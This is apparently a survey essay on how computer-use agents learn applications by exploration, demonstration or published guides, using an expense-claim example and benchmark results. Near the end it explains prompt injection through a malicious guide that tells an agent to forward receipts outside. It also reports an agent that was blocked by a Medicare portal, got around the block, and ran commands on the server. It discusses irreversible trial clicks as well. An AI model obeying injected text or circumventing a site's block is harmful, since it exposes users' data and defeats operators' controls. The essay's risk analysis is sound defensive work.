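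OSExpert's results suggest that a model needs to know the procedure for a task, not just the application. An agent may know where every menu is without knowing how to combine several of them. OSExpert's lead over earlier agents was about as large on long tasks in LibreOffice, a well-known program, as in the less familiar Tableau. Exploration added little only on ordinary LibreOffice tasks.

A stronger model can gain more from a library of skills than a weaker one, since choosing the right skill and filling in its details takes some ability. *CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave three models several hundred skills that engineers had written for common Windows programs. The skills added 5.2 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 15.6 for GPT-5, the strongest of the three. With these skills, GPT-5 completed only 33% of the tasks at its minimum reasoning setting, compared with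 50% at the next setting up.

On the same 64 office tasks, *Work2Skill* had models use notes ("skills") written by a different model. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rose from 6% to 14% with notes from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 23% to 39% with notes from the small model, though its partial-credit score hardly changed. Even good notes did little for a model that couldn't carry them out. Notes seem to help most when a model is capable enough to follow them but doesn't already know the procedure.

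This can still be true of the most capable models. *Learn from Move* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar environments with a first-person view. The researchers added two sentences to its instructions, one telling it to explore before attempting the task and the other saying that the view was first-person. Its success rate rose by 26 percentage points in one environment and 20 in another, on 50 attempts each. The researchers didn't test the two sentences separately, so some of the gain may have come from the hint about the view.

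## Which way of learning gives better notes

Since an agent can succeed with poor notes or fail with good ones, five questions test the notes themselves:

1. Are they true? A note that the paperclip opens past claims is false if the icon attaches a receipt.
2. How much of the application do they cover?
3. Do they carry over to a changed task, such as a fare in euros with two receipts?
4. Do they include a way to check that the task has succeeded?
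5. Do they stay current when the vendor redesigns a form or the finance office changes a rule?

Researchers have mostly studied these questions indirectly, by giving notes to an agent and counting the tasks it completes.

### Three entries for one application

Zhang and colleagues' AppAgent infers what a control does from the screens before and after an action. It keeps a separate entry for each control and, during execution, reads only the entries that apply to the current screen.

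In the expense application, an entry of this kind might be:

> Paperclip icon. Tapping it opens a file picker. The chosen file appears under "Receipts". A second file replaces the first.

The last sentence would come from a second visit. The entry describes what the icon does but not when to use it. AppAgent writes entries in this form even when it learns from a human demonstration, so it ends up with a list of controls rather than a sequence of steps.

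A skill from *Work2Skill* keeps the sequence. The colleague's recording might produce this:

> To claim a train fare:
> 1. Open the new portal and start a claim.
> 2. Choose "Travel", so that the project field appears.
> 3. Enter the date, the amount and the project code for the trip.
> 4. Attach the tax receipt rather than the booking confirmation.
> 5. Compare the total on the form with the receipt.
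> 6. Click Submit.

This skill would handle most train fares correctly, but it doesn't include the reason for step 4. If an employee has lost the receipt and has only a card statement, the agent can't tell whether the finance office would accept that.

Exploration can also produce a record of failure, as OSExpert's does:

> Line menu, Convert. Four attempts on a claim in pounds changed nothing. Not yet tried on a claim in another currency.

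The last sentence of that entry guards against the mistaken refusal described earlier. Recordings seldom lead to such entries because the colleague already knows which controls work, and *Work2Skill* instructs the model writing the skill to leave out retries unless they teach a way to recover from a problem.

### How much the writer could see

An agent that compares two screenshots can write a false note when an action has no visible effect. A recording contains more kinds of evidence, and *Work2Skill* tested how much they contribute. GPT-5.5 wrote skills for the 64 MyPCBench office tasks again, each time with some of the evidence missing, and then attempted the tasks with those skills.

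With all the evidence, the agent completed 31 tasks and had an average partial-credit score of 85.3. Removing any one of the saved still images, the names of the controls or the log of keys and clicks reduced the number of completed tasks by 9 to 14 and the score by 5 to 11 points. Removing the images lowered the score most, to 74.6, about what GPT-5.5 scored with no notes. Removing the log lowered the number of completed tasks most, to 17, compared with 15 with no notes.

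That effect seems too large to take at face value. The model still had the video when it lost the still images, so it could have extracted the same moments itself. The test without the log also removed the highlights that mark each click on the images. All the reduced versions also used a different prompt, and changing the prompt alone had lowered the score by four tasks in the experiment described earlier. A lower score also doesn't show whether the notes were false or incomplete.

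One result supports recording the names of controls. Skills written only from a text list of actions and the controls they affected worked better than skills written only from the video. For the expense application, the list would include "click the Attach receipt button", while the video would show a pointer over a paperclip icon.

The model that writes the notes matters too. As the previous section described, GPT-5.5 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B each tried skills that the other had written. Comparing different notes with the same reader gives a better measure of their quality:

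| Model carrying out the tasks | No notes | Notes from Qwen3.5-9B | Notes from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 64 | 25 of 64 | 31 of 64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 9 of 64 |

GPT-5.5 completed six more tasks with its own notes than with the small model's, but the small model completed only one more with GPT-5.5's notes than with its own. A test with a weak agent could therefore miss most of the difference between good and mediocre notes.

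### Notes without experience

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills supplied by contributors and checked by reviewers with skills that agents wrote for themselves. The benchmark has 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and office work, which agents do by typing commands in a terminal. The checked skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

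For three of those combinations, the researchers also had an agent write skills before a fresh agent attempted the task:

| Model and software | Change with checked skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

In all three cases, agents did worse with self-written skills than with no skills. Li and colleagues examined the attempts and found that some skills confidently stated things that were wrong. In other attempts, the problem was not what the notes claimed. Either the second agent never found the skill, or the writing stage had taken the place of work on the task.

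This is not evidence against exploration, because the writing agent was told not to solve the task. It could inspect the files it needed to understand the work, but an explorer that has opened the Line menu and tried Convert four times can also report what those actions did.

*EvoClawBench* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing notes from experience. Its 100 tasks include processing invoices, analysing logs and extracting data from documents. An agent first attempts a task without a skill, then writes one from a summary of the attempt that includes its grade. A fresh session repeats the task with the skill available. *EvoClawBench* also tested skills written beforehand, as in SkillsBench.

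These are the average scores with nanobot, one of two programs they used to run the models:

| Model | No skill | Skill written before trying | Skill written after trying | Skills written after trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.13 | 96.73 | 96.17 | 100 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 90.97 | 92.90 | 94.50 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.71 | 87.41 | 89.77 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.77 | 4.80 | 0.99 | 0 |
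| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.45 | 59.90 | 54.33 | 39 |

DeepSeek's score collapsed to 0.99 after its own first attempt, but the last column shows that it wrote no skills at that stage. Bad notes therefore can't explain the collapse, and some other part of the process must have failed. With the other program, OpenClaw, both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 fell to about zero after a first attempt, also without having written any skills. In the remaining seven combinations of model and program, the score changed by between −2.1 and +3.5 points, which is hard to tell apart from no effect because each task ran only once.

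A small control experiment gives another reason for caution. On four tasks, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 54.2 points without a skill, 58.3 with one it had written beforehand and 74.1 with an empty skill file. Since the empty file contained no guidance, its 20-point rise over no skill must have come from the altered prompt, the fresh start or chance. Peng and colleagues also conclude that a gain after adding notes may have little to do with their content. *Work2Skill* partly avoids this problem because it presented all three kinds of notes in the same wrapper, so the wrapper can't explain why one kind did better than the others.

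### From a terminal to a screen

The size of these effects probably won't carry over to applications that an agent operates by clicking. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to graphical interfaces. In a terminal, an agent can read a file exactly and usually gets an error message in words, and a skill can include a script that does part of the work. By contrast, notes for the expense application mainly need to identify the right control and describe what should happen after a click.

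The choice of tasks and skills in SkillsBench also favours notes. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The researchers drew the skills from the top quarter by quality, and these averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general circulation. The gain of 16.6 points is therefore what very good notes add on tasks where notes make a difference. It also applies to only one version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the set of tasks and some of the skills have changed between versions, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

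AppAgent did best with notes that people had written by hand, which gives some support, for tasks on screens, to the finding that people write better notes than agents. But someone who carefully writes a guide does more than someone who records an ordinary claim, and neither result shows that notes derived from a recording would match a handwritten guide.

*SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence for skills comes from experiments in which someone has picked the right skill for the task. In an office, an employee's agent would have to choose from the company's whole library, which might contain three older versions of the train fare skill as well as the current one.

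### Coverage and length

Exploration can cover more of an application than a demonstration, since it can reach menus that a recording of one claim leaves out. Whether the agent benefits from the extra coverage depends on how much it has to read at once.

In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, but tasks with four or more gained only 10. Length had an even larger effect:

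| Length of the skills | Gain in success rate |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 points |
| Standard | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 points |

These figures appear to compare different tasks, so the pattern may be partly because harder tasks come with longer documents. On 13 of the 87 tasks, even the checked skills lowered success. Looking at individual attempts, the researchers also found that some skills prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used.

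An agent that learns by exploring can split its notes into separate entries. AppAgent's entries can cover hundreds of controls without filling the prompt, because the agent reads only those for the current screen. A procedure is harder to divide this way, because an agent on the receipt screen may still need the instruction to check the total later.

AppAgent's test on the photo editor Lightroom suggests that notes can also lead an agent to do too much. The agent edited five flawed photographs, and people ranked the results. With notes from demonstrations, it used 5.8 tools on average and its edits had an average rank of 1.95, where lower is better. With handwritten notes, it used 4.0 tools and did slightly better, at 1.75. Without notes, it used 2.4 tools and did worst, at 2.30. Five photographs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the test left out notes from exploration.

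### From one claim to the next

*Work2Skill*'s 64 altered tasks are the most direct test of whether notes from a recording carry over. The researchers changed what the user asked for but stayed within the same applications, and the models reused their old skills without revising them. These are the numbers of tasks completed:

| Model | Original, no notes | Original, with skill | Altered, no notes | Altered, with skill |
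|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

On the altered tasks, the skills raised success rates by 6.25 to 9.38 percentage points. Three of the models gained about as many tasks as they had on the originals. GPT-5.5's gain fell from 16 tasks to 6, mainly because its score without notes was higher on the altered tasks than on the originals.

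The tasks were altered in very different ways. One flight booking had a new destination, date and seat. An investment task changed from finding the three largest holdings to finding the two smallest. A tax task changed from continuing an unfinished return to inspecting a filed one without editing it. The flight booking mainly requires new values in the old procedure, but the tax task is close to a different job, and following the old steps too literally could change a return that the user wanted left alone. The published averages don't separate these cases, so they don't show how much a request can change before a skill stops helping.

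Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested whether the layout of a recording affects how well an agent uses it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 demonstrations of tasks in Google Slides. The flat version listed every click and keystroke in order. The structured version grouped the same actions under headings such as "Select title element" and "Apply bold formatting", stated what should be true before and after each group, and marked values that might change. Two intermediate versions had only some of these features.

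The agent attempted each of 43 vaguely worded tasks three times in every condition, and a task counted as passed if at least two attempts succeeded:

| What the agent received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 33 of 43 |
| Flat list | 37 of 43 |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 37 of 43 |
| Grouped actions with type labels | 39 of 43 |
| Grouped actions with all the annotations | 39 of 43 |

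Xing and colleagues conclude that recorders should group actions under headings, but their statistically significant result (p = 0.031) compares the grouped version with no demonstration. The grouped and flat versions differed on two tasks, "make title and subtitle consistent" and making a slide look professional. Both tasks favored the grouped version, but a two-to-none split is not statistically significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.5).

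The agent had passed both of those tasks in all three attempts without a demonstration. It gained the other six tasks from both the structured and flat versions. So the agent learned the same things from the recordings in either layout, and grouping the steps at most prevented a flat list from confusing it. That is still a reason to group them, since it takes little effort, but the title's claim that hierarchical structure "beats" flat logs is stronger than the evidence supports.

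On 42 precisely worded tasks, no version of the demonstration made a significant difference. On two of them, the agent succeeded without help but failed with every version, because the recording contained positions or colours that didn't fit the task. Marking some values as variable didn't solve the problem. In the expense application, an agent making the same mistake would copy code 4471 from the colleague's claim onto a claim for another client's trip.

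### A way to know that it worked

The additional statements about what should be true after each group of steps made no difference in Google Slides. They might still help a computer-use agent. In this experiment, the model wrote a complete plan and a program carried it out through the application's programming interface, so the model couldn't look at the slide halfway through and compare it with the notes.

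A stronger hint comes from the notes that lowered Opus 4.8's success rate on MyPCBench from 42.19% to 34.38%. *Work2Skill* made these notes by applying ShowUI-Aloha's method to the same recordings it used for its own, more successful skills. The comparison kept only the action from each of ShowUI-Aloha's four-part captions, so Opus received a list of steps without reasons or any way to recognise success.

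The missing parts may explain the drop, but so may chance. The drop was five tasks, and by the calculation used for AppAgent, a net difference of five can't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Opus's partial-credit score fell only from 81.5 to 79.3.

The skill for the restaurant task described earlier has a fuller set of checks. Before the final click, the agent compares the restaurant, date, party size and note with the request, and cancels if any is wrong. Afterwards, it opens the list of reservations and looks for the new booking. It then checks that the favourites are still saved, without clicking a heart that is already filled, because a second click would unsave the restaurant.

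An explorer could find out what the second click does by trying it, whereas a person who gets the task right the first time wouldn't show it. A person is more likely to know which details to check. Both methods miss what happens after an expense claim is submitted. The application may report "Submitted" straight away, but the finance office might reject the claim three days later, after the recording or exploration has stopped.

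### When the screen or the rule changes

The altered tasks in *Work2Skill* changed the user's request, not the interface, so they don't test whether notes remain accurate when an interface changes. The form of the notes gives some indication of which would still work after a redesign. AppAgent links each entry to the developer's identifier for a control or, if there is none, builds one from the control's type, size and content. In that case, slightly enlarging a paperclip icon could break the link to its entry, even if the icon still attaches a receipt. *Work2Skill* instructs the model to identify controls by their meaning, so "choose Travel" would still work if the menu moved, though perhaps not if the vendor renamed the category "Journeys".

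After a redesign, exploring again is easier than recording again, as long as the agent also retries the functions that failed before. For a new rule from the finance office, recording is easier. If the office stops accepting claims older than 60 days but the form still lets people submit them, an agent exploring the form will find nothing to correct in its notes. A colleague who has had a claim returned can record a new walkthrough or add the rule to the skill.

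## What each way of learning can damage or expose

An employee who asks an agent to claim her train fare wants one claim to reach her manager. The way the agent learned the expense application can add others, such as a half-empty claim from an exploring agent or a made-up one from a colleague who staged a recording. It can also leave bank details in a folder of screenshots. The risks depend on both the source of the knowledge and the phase of the work:

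| Phase | Exploration | Demonstration | Published guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| While learning | Trial clicks can send, buy or delete | The recorded task really happens | Reading changes nothing, but practice can |
| In stored material | Screenshots of every page the agent opened | Secrets and old values from the recording | Errors or traps from the guide |
| During execution | Notes may misdescribe a dangerous control | The agent may repeat old values or outdated steps | The agent may follow false or malicious instructions |

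### A trial click on a live account

An exploring agent learns what a control does by using it, so it can send an unfinished e-mail, place an order in a shopping app, or delete someone's draft in the expense application. Zhang and colleagues allowed AppAgent up to 40 exploration steps in apps that included Gmail, the messaging app Telegram and the shopping app Temu. They argue that working through the screen improves security and privacy, because the agent needs no deep access to the phone's system. But an agent logged in as the user can still press Send, Buy and Delete on the screen.

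Suppose 1% of an explorer's actions leave a lasting change that nobody wanted, and that each action carries the same independent risk. The chance of at least one such change in 40 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. The 1% is only an illustration, since the true rate depends on the application and the agent. To keep the chance over 40 steps down to 1%, no more than about one action in 4,000 could leave an unwanted change. Longer exploration needs a much lower rate. At 1%, the roughly 12,000 actions that MAGE's agent took to practise in Slack would leave about 120 lasting changes.

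The formula also gives every click the same risk, but most clicks only open a menu, and nearly all the risk comes from a few buttons. In the earlier estimate, the expense application had 600 combinations of screen and control. If 1% of them are dangerous, an agent that tries every combination will trigger all six dangerous ones, so its chance of causing a lasting change is 100%, not 33%.

An agent that explores by attempting a task will press fewer buttons than one exploring without a task, but it is more likely to press the ones that complete the task. If AppAgent's task is to send an e-mail, successful exploration sends one, and the agent sends another when the user later requests the same task.

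AppAgent's explorer backs out of pages that seem irrelevant, which saves time, but a relevant action isn't necessarily safe. In an expense application, for example, the Submit button is clearly relevant, and it is also the control most likely to bother the manager.

In AppAgent v2, Li and colleagues kept a test of relevance that the agent applies after each action. A model compares the screens before and after the action, then decides whether it was a wrong turn, had no effect, left more to do or succeeded. After a wrong turn, the agent goes back and adds the action to a list of useless ones. This may keep it from repeating the mistake, but going back only changes the page. If the agent has just sent an e-mail, pressing Back returns it to the inbox but does not unsend the e-mail.

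*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls the underlying problem "irreversibility blindness". An agent with this problem clicks "Confirm Delete" as readily as "Next", because it requires the same level of confidence for both. Suppose it is 95% sure of its choice each time. If a wrong click on "Next" wastes ten seconds and a wrong click on "Confirm Delete" destroys two hours of work, the expected losses are

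$$0.05 \times 10 = 0.5 \text{ seconds} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.05 \times 7{,}200 = 360 \text{ seconds}$$

To bring the second figure down to half a second, the agent would have to be about 99.993% sure before deleting anything. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake.

It recommends low-risk actions, such as hovering over a control or scrolling, before the agent commits to anything. Hovering over the paperclip may bring up the label "Attach receipt", so the agent would learn what the button does without clicking it. Hovering works less well for Submit, because the label would probably just say "Submit" and the agent would still not know that the button e-mails the manager and locks the form.

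### What a reset can undo

OSExpert's restarts undo nearly all the damage an agent does in a word processor with a sample file, but they cannot recall a message that someone has already received.

Restarting can even multiply the damage, because the agent repeats the stored actions that lead to the next untried control. Suppose Submit opens a confirmation page with three buttons. To try each button, the agent has to return to that page by clicking Submit again. If the stored actions begin with creating a new claim, the manager receives one claim from the first click and three more from the repeats.

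Running an agent on a simulated phone, as Li and colleagues did with AppAgent v2, protects a real handset from bad settings and deleted files. But if the agent is signed in to a real e-mail account, its messages still go to real people. Han and colleagues, who also studied agents that explore phone apps, used controlled devices and test accounts. They warn that an agent's wrong actions can change an app in unintended ways, especially outside a research setting.

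An agent exploring a test account can't buy anything if the account has no payment card, and is unlikely to bother anyone if it has no contacts. But the agent may also learn less, because forms that depend on a past or rejected claim never appear in an empty account. The company could add a made-up manager and a few rejected claims, but that would take some of the staff time that exploration was meant to save.

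The calculation above uses an invented rate because measurements are hard to find. A brief literature search found no study that counts side effects during exploration or compares them with those of recording demonstrations, although such studies may exist. AppAgent's published success rates can't supply the missing rate because they measure how the agent performed after exploring. They would be the same whether it had sent no stray messages or twenty while exploring.

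### The task a person really performs

While a coworker records a demonstration, the agent only watches. Zhang and colleagues value this mainly for efficiency, since it keeps the agent off irrelevant pages. It also means that any damage at this stage is caused by a person who probably understands what the Submit button will do.

A person who demonstrates a task also carries it out. OpenAI tells users to perform the workflow on their Mac while its software records, and its examples include booking a parking space and publishing a video. These demonstrations leave the space booked and the video public.

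Booking a real parking space while recording a demonstration is harmless if the demonstrator needed the space anyway. A colleague who has a train fare to claim can record herself claiming it, and the manager receives a valid claim. But if she makes up a journey for the recording, or repeats a real claim because the first recording missed a step, the manager receives a false or duplicate claim. She could stop just before Submit, but the skill would then lack its last step and any check that the claim had gone through.

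If she stages a claim, she should stop recording before she withdraws it. Otherwise, the agent might learn to withdraw each new claim after filing it. OpenAI advises users to stop recording when the workflow is complete, before any unrelated cleanup.

On a live account, demonstrating a job that needs doing anyway is probably the safer way to teach an agent, because it adds no transactions, while exploration can add many. This advantage shrinks if the company has a disposable copy of the application with no connection to real people or money. An agent can submit forms there repeatedly without affecting either, and exploration mainly requires computing time and the work of setting up the copy.

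### What stays in the files

OpenAI also advises people to use realistic inputs in a recording but to leave out secrets and sensitive data. Doing both is difficult for an expense claim. A realistic claim may show the colleague's home address, her bank account and the client she visited. If she hides her address by making one up, she is filing a false claim unless she has a test account.

The recording can also capture other information by accident, because it may include anything she opens during the demonstration. If she looks for the receipt in her inbox, the subject lines of a dozen other e-mails could appear too, and could remain in the screenshots that Anthropic's recorder saves with the task.

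A private detail can reach more people if it ends up in the skill itself. OpenAI suggests packaging a workflow as a plugin to distribute it across a team, so a bank account number that the model copied into the steps would go to the whole team. The colleague can find such a number by reading the draft before she shares it, which is much easier than checking every frame of a video.

Exploration has a similar privacy problem, and the broad coverage that makes it attractive may also expose more. Han and colleagues point out that screenshots from exploration can contain sensitive information if the agent uses a real personal account, and they did not publish their own raw screenshots. A recording of one claim might show five of the expense application's 30 screens, while a thorough explorer opens all 30, including past claims and the page with the bank details.

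Notes can reveal less than the screenshots they are based on. In AppAgent v2, Li and colleagues instruct the model to describe a control's general function. A button that opens a chat with John, for example, should be described only as opening a chat window. This makes the note useful for other chats and keeps John's name out of the description. But the database has separate fields for a control's visible label and text, so his name could still be stored there.

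Good notes can also reduce harm later. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* describes a format in which an exploring agent lists safe ways to inspect the app and, separately, any controls that are risky or change something. Each skill also has a place for safety advice and ways to recover from a failure, and the agent must not invent a recovery route. In the expense application, the notes could list "open past claims" as safe and "Submit" as a control that changes something.

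It is hard for the agent to find out which list a control belongs on. It can guess from a name like "Delete", but an unlabelled icon offers few clues. One pattern the agent can cite as evidence is "entity lifecycle", which presumably means creating an item, changing it and removing it. An agent can't confirm a whole lifecycle without making changes in somebody's account, though the resulting warning may protect every later user.

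### Old values and old steps

A demonstration can do harm during execution if it is too specific. When an agent copies an unsuitable colour from a recording onto a slide, as in the Google Slides experiment, the mistake is easy to notice and correct. But if the agent copies project code 4471 from the colleague's train fare, the form accepts it and the wrong client pays for the journey.

An old value in a skill is more dangerous than a missing one. If the project code is blank, the agent has to find it or ask for it, but if the skill contains 4471, the agent can carry on and produce a claim that looks complete. OpenAI advises users to name the varying inputs before recording, but this protects the user only if she remembers all of them. She will probably think of the date and the amount, but she may forget the project code if most of her trips are for one client.

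A recording can also teach an agent to ignore a warning. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes confirmation dialogs and undo functions as natural cues that an action needs care. Suppose the colleague's fare is slightly over the company's limit, a box asks whether to continue, and she clicks Yes because her manager has already approved it. The recording shows the click but not the approval. An agent that learns to click Yes whenever the box appears will dismiss the warning on every over-limit claim, including those no manager has approved.

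Steps also go out of date. Han and colleagues warn that following stale or unreliable notes without question can cause failures in apps that change. Often the agent gets stuck, which wastes time but harms nobody. It is worse when the agent can still follow the old step but the result is different. If the vendor swaps the Save Draft and Submit buttons, an agent with the note "click the button on the right" will submit a claim that the employee wanted to finish later.

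Notes from exploration have the same weakness. An agent using either kind of notes should compare the button's name with the step's purpose before clicking.

### Instructions from strangers

Published guides are the safest source while the agent is only reading, because it can't send a claim to anyone by reading a manual. This no longer holds if developers add practice in a live account, as MAGE's training would do. Even without such practice, the agent might reveal personal details by including them in its search terms.

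The risk comes when the agent later acts on what a stranger wrote. Some guides are wrong because the software has changed. An old post might recommend deleting a stuck claim and starting again, which was good advice when deleted claims went to a recycle bin. If the vendor has since removed the bin, an agent that follows the post permanently deletes the claim and its attached receipts.

Someone could also write a wrong guide on purpose. A page about filing expenses might include an extra step, such as forwarding all receipts to an outside address. A person would probably find that odd, but a model receives the user's request and the page as text in the same prompt, and it can mistake an instruction on the page for something the user wants. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

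Filters that select useful guides don't necessarily exclude harmful ones. A malicious tutorial on exactly the right task would easily pass the relevance check in the video system described earlier, just as Submit passes AppAgent's check.

There is little evidence of actual damage. Some agents in *DocOS* relied on third-party blogs, which shows that agents will use untrusted sources but not how often this causes harm. The experiments on outdated manuals and unsuitable tutorials measured wasted steps and failed tasks, not deleted files or leaked receipts.

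A company can lower the risk by giving the agent a fixed copy of the vendor's manual instead of letting it search the web. This works for MAGE's method, which needs only one manual. But the agent then loses access to the bookkeepers' videos and the forum answers, some of which may be better than the manual. With a colleague's recording, the company knows who made it and can ask her about a strange step, an advantage that has little to do with the recording's format.

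### Exploring in the middle of a task

An agent without notes also explores, but it does so while carrying out someone's request. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and then turned to a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the site blocked the agent and the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI told the government that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'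 records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Much of the technical detail comes from OpenAI because the government published its review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The agent was doing research, not learning an application for later use, and the case can't show whether exploration is riskier than demonstration, but it does show that an agent on an unfamiliar site may try to get around a refusal.

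One protection during execution is to have a person take over at dangerous moments. Li and colleagues built this into AppAgent v2, which checks the current screen for whether the next steps involve something sensitive, such as an account password, a payment or another privacy concern. If they do, the agent hands control to the user, who completes that part and types "finish". The agent then continues the task and keeps no information from the part the user did.

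Li and colleagues show examples of the check working but don't report how often it misses a sensitive screen or interrupts unnecessarily. They describe it only for the deployment phase, when the agent carries out a user's task. Their published exploration prompts don't include the check, though these prompts leave out some of the detailed instructions. An agent could therefore press a Pay button by itself while learning, then hand the same payment screen to the user during deployment.

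The categories also fail to cover the Submit button on the expense claim. Clicking it requires no password and takes no money from the employee, so the agent may not recognise it as sensitive. Adding "anything that sends information to another person" would cover it, but the agent would then interrupt the employee for every claim. She might accept that during execution, since she can compare the total with the receipt before she clicks. During exploration, someone would have to be on hand whenever the agent reached a button like this. The agent could then explore overnight only if it skipped those buttons and left their effects out of its notes.

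## When a demonstration makes exploration unnecessary

The employee with the train fare doesn't need an agent that understands the whole expense application. She needs one correct claim. A colleague's recording can be enough for that, with no exploration beforehand, if four conditions hold:

1. The recording covers every consequential step, meaning every step where a different choice would change the result.
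2. The interface is the same as when the colleague made the recording.
3. The notes mark which inputs vary from one claim to the next.
4. The agent can check whether it has succeeded.

If all four conditions hold, exploration could still teach the agent more about the application, but nothing it needs for this task. The conditions apply to one task at a time.

A claim for an ordinary train fare meets these conditions fairly well. The recording shows every step from the new portal to Submit, and unless the vendor has updated the application, every control is still where the recording shows it. The skill lists the inputs, and after submitting, the agent can look for the new claim among the past ones. Exploring first would mainly add a risk of creating stray claims, and that risk grows with each trial click.

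Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee success. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) tested a nearly ideal case on 33 long office tasks. For each one, the agent received a demonstration of the same task, taken from a strong agent's successful run, and started from the same files. The demonstrations raised the success rate from 17.2% to 35.4% and average progress from 67.9% to 81.1%, but the agent still failed almost two thirds of the tasks. The comparison didn't include an exploring agent, so it can't show whether exploration would have prevented any of those failures.

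### Breaking the conditions one at a time

Suppose the finance office returns a claim after two days because the receipt is illegible. The first condition fails because the colleague's own claim went through, so her recording doesn't show how to fix a returned one. The fourth condition is also weaker than it looked, since "Submitted" didn't mean that the office had accepted the claim.

Exploration may not help here because, even in a test copy that already contains a rejected claim, the agent couldn't learn from the form what the finance office considers legible. Someone who has corrected such a claim could record the steps in a few minutes.

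Before anyone can help, the agent has to detect that its recording doesn't fit. In *Quick on the Uptake*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a simple test for this into a system for phone agents. The system compares the new request with each recorded one by meaning, much as MAGE matches a request with sections of a manual. It reuses a recorded procedure only if the closest match scores above a set threshold.

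Sentence similarity is a rough test of whether a recording covers a request. "Submit my train fare" and "resubmit my train fare" are almost the same sentence but need different procedures. "Get my money back for the Leeds trip" might fall below the similarity threshold even though the recording covers it completely.

Suppose the vendor moves Submit from the bottom of the form to a new review page. The effect depends on how the agent uses its recording. *Instruction Agent* strictly follows the demonstrated steps, which helps it keep to the user's way of working but leaves it ill-equipped to handle a step that no longer exists.

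The agent in *UI-Mate* treats a demonstration as advice. Software first divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a visible sign of completion and a description of the actions without screen coordinates. The agent sees every goal but only the current subtask's detailed steps, and it moves on when the screen shows the sign of completion. If the demonstration and the live screen disagree, the agent follows the screen. Its training included demonstrations that matched the screen, diverged from it or were unrelated to it.

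Such an agent could notice that Submit was gone and find the review page. This takes a little exploration, but opening a page or two is mostly harmless. Zhang and colleagues likewise claim that the procedures their ShowUI-Aloha agent learns still work when layouts shift or a dialog appears unexpectedly. There is less evidence for this flexibility than for agents' ability to follow a recording. *UI-Mate*'s benchmark pairs 45 of its tasks with human recordings of related but different tasks, yet its main tests of demonstrations use only recordings of the same task.

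The third condition fails when an employee comes back from Lille with a fare in euros. The colleague's recorded claim was in pounds, so nobody marked the currency as something that varies. The change may only mean picking a different value from a menu, but if it also requires an extra step, such as the Convert command, the recording lacks a consequential step as well.

Exploration is useful here. On a draft claim, the agent could change the currency and see whether the total updates, without submitting anything. But it couldn't find out by exploring whether the finance office wants the exchange rate for the day of travel or the rate on the card statement. The old recording would probably still help, since skills raised success in *Work2Skill* even on tasks where the request had changed.

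### Off the demonstrated path

In each of these cases, the agent reaches a screen that isn't in the recording. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), the classic analysis of this problem, showed that when a model is trained to copy an expert's actions, its mistakes can compound, because each action affects the model's next input.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, measured on the states that the expert visits. Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ the expert and $\hat{\pi}$ the imitator, then

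$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 35-step task goes through without error 70% of the time:

$$0.99^{35} \approx 0.70$$

How much the other 30% matters depends on what the agent does after a mistake. If it returns to the path at once, it takes 0.35 wrong steps on average. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, the average is 5.6. For a 70-step task, the first average doubles to 0.7, while the second rises to 20. The bound is higher still, at about 12 wrong steps for the shorter task and 49 for the longer one.

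Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. Train the imitator on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the imitator attempt the task, and save every state it reaches, including those the expert would have avoided.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of those states.
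4. Add her answers to the data, train again on everything, and repeat.

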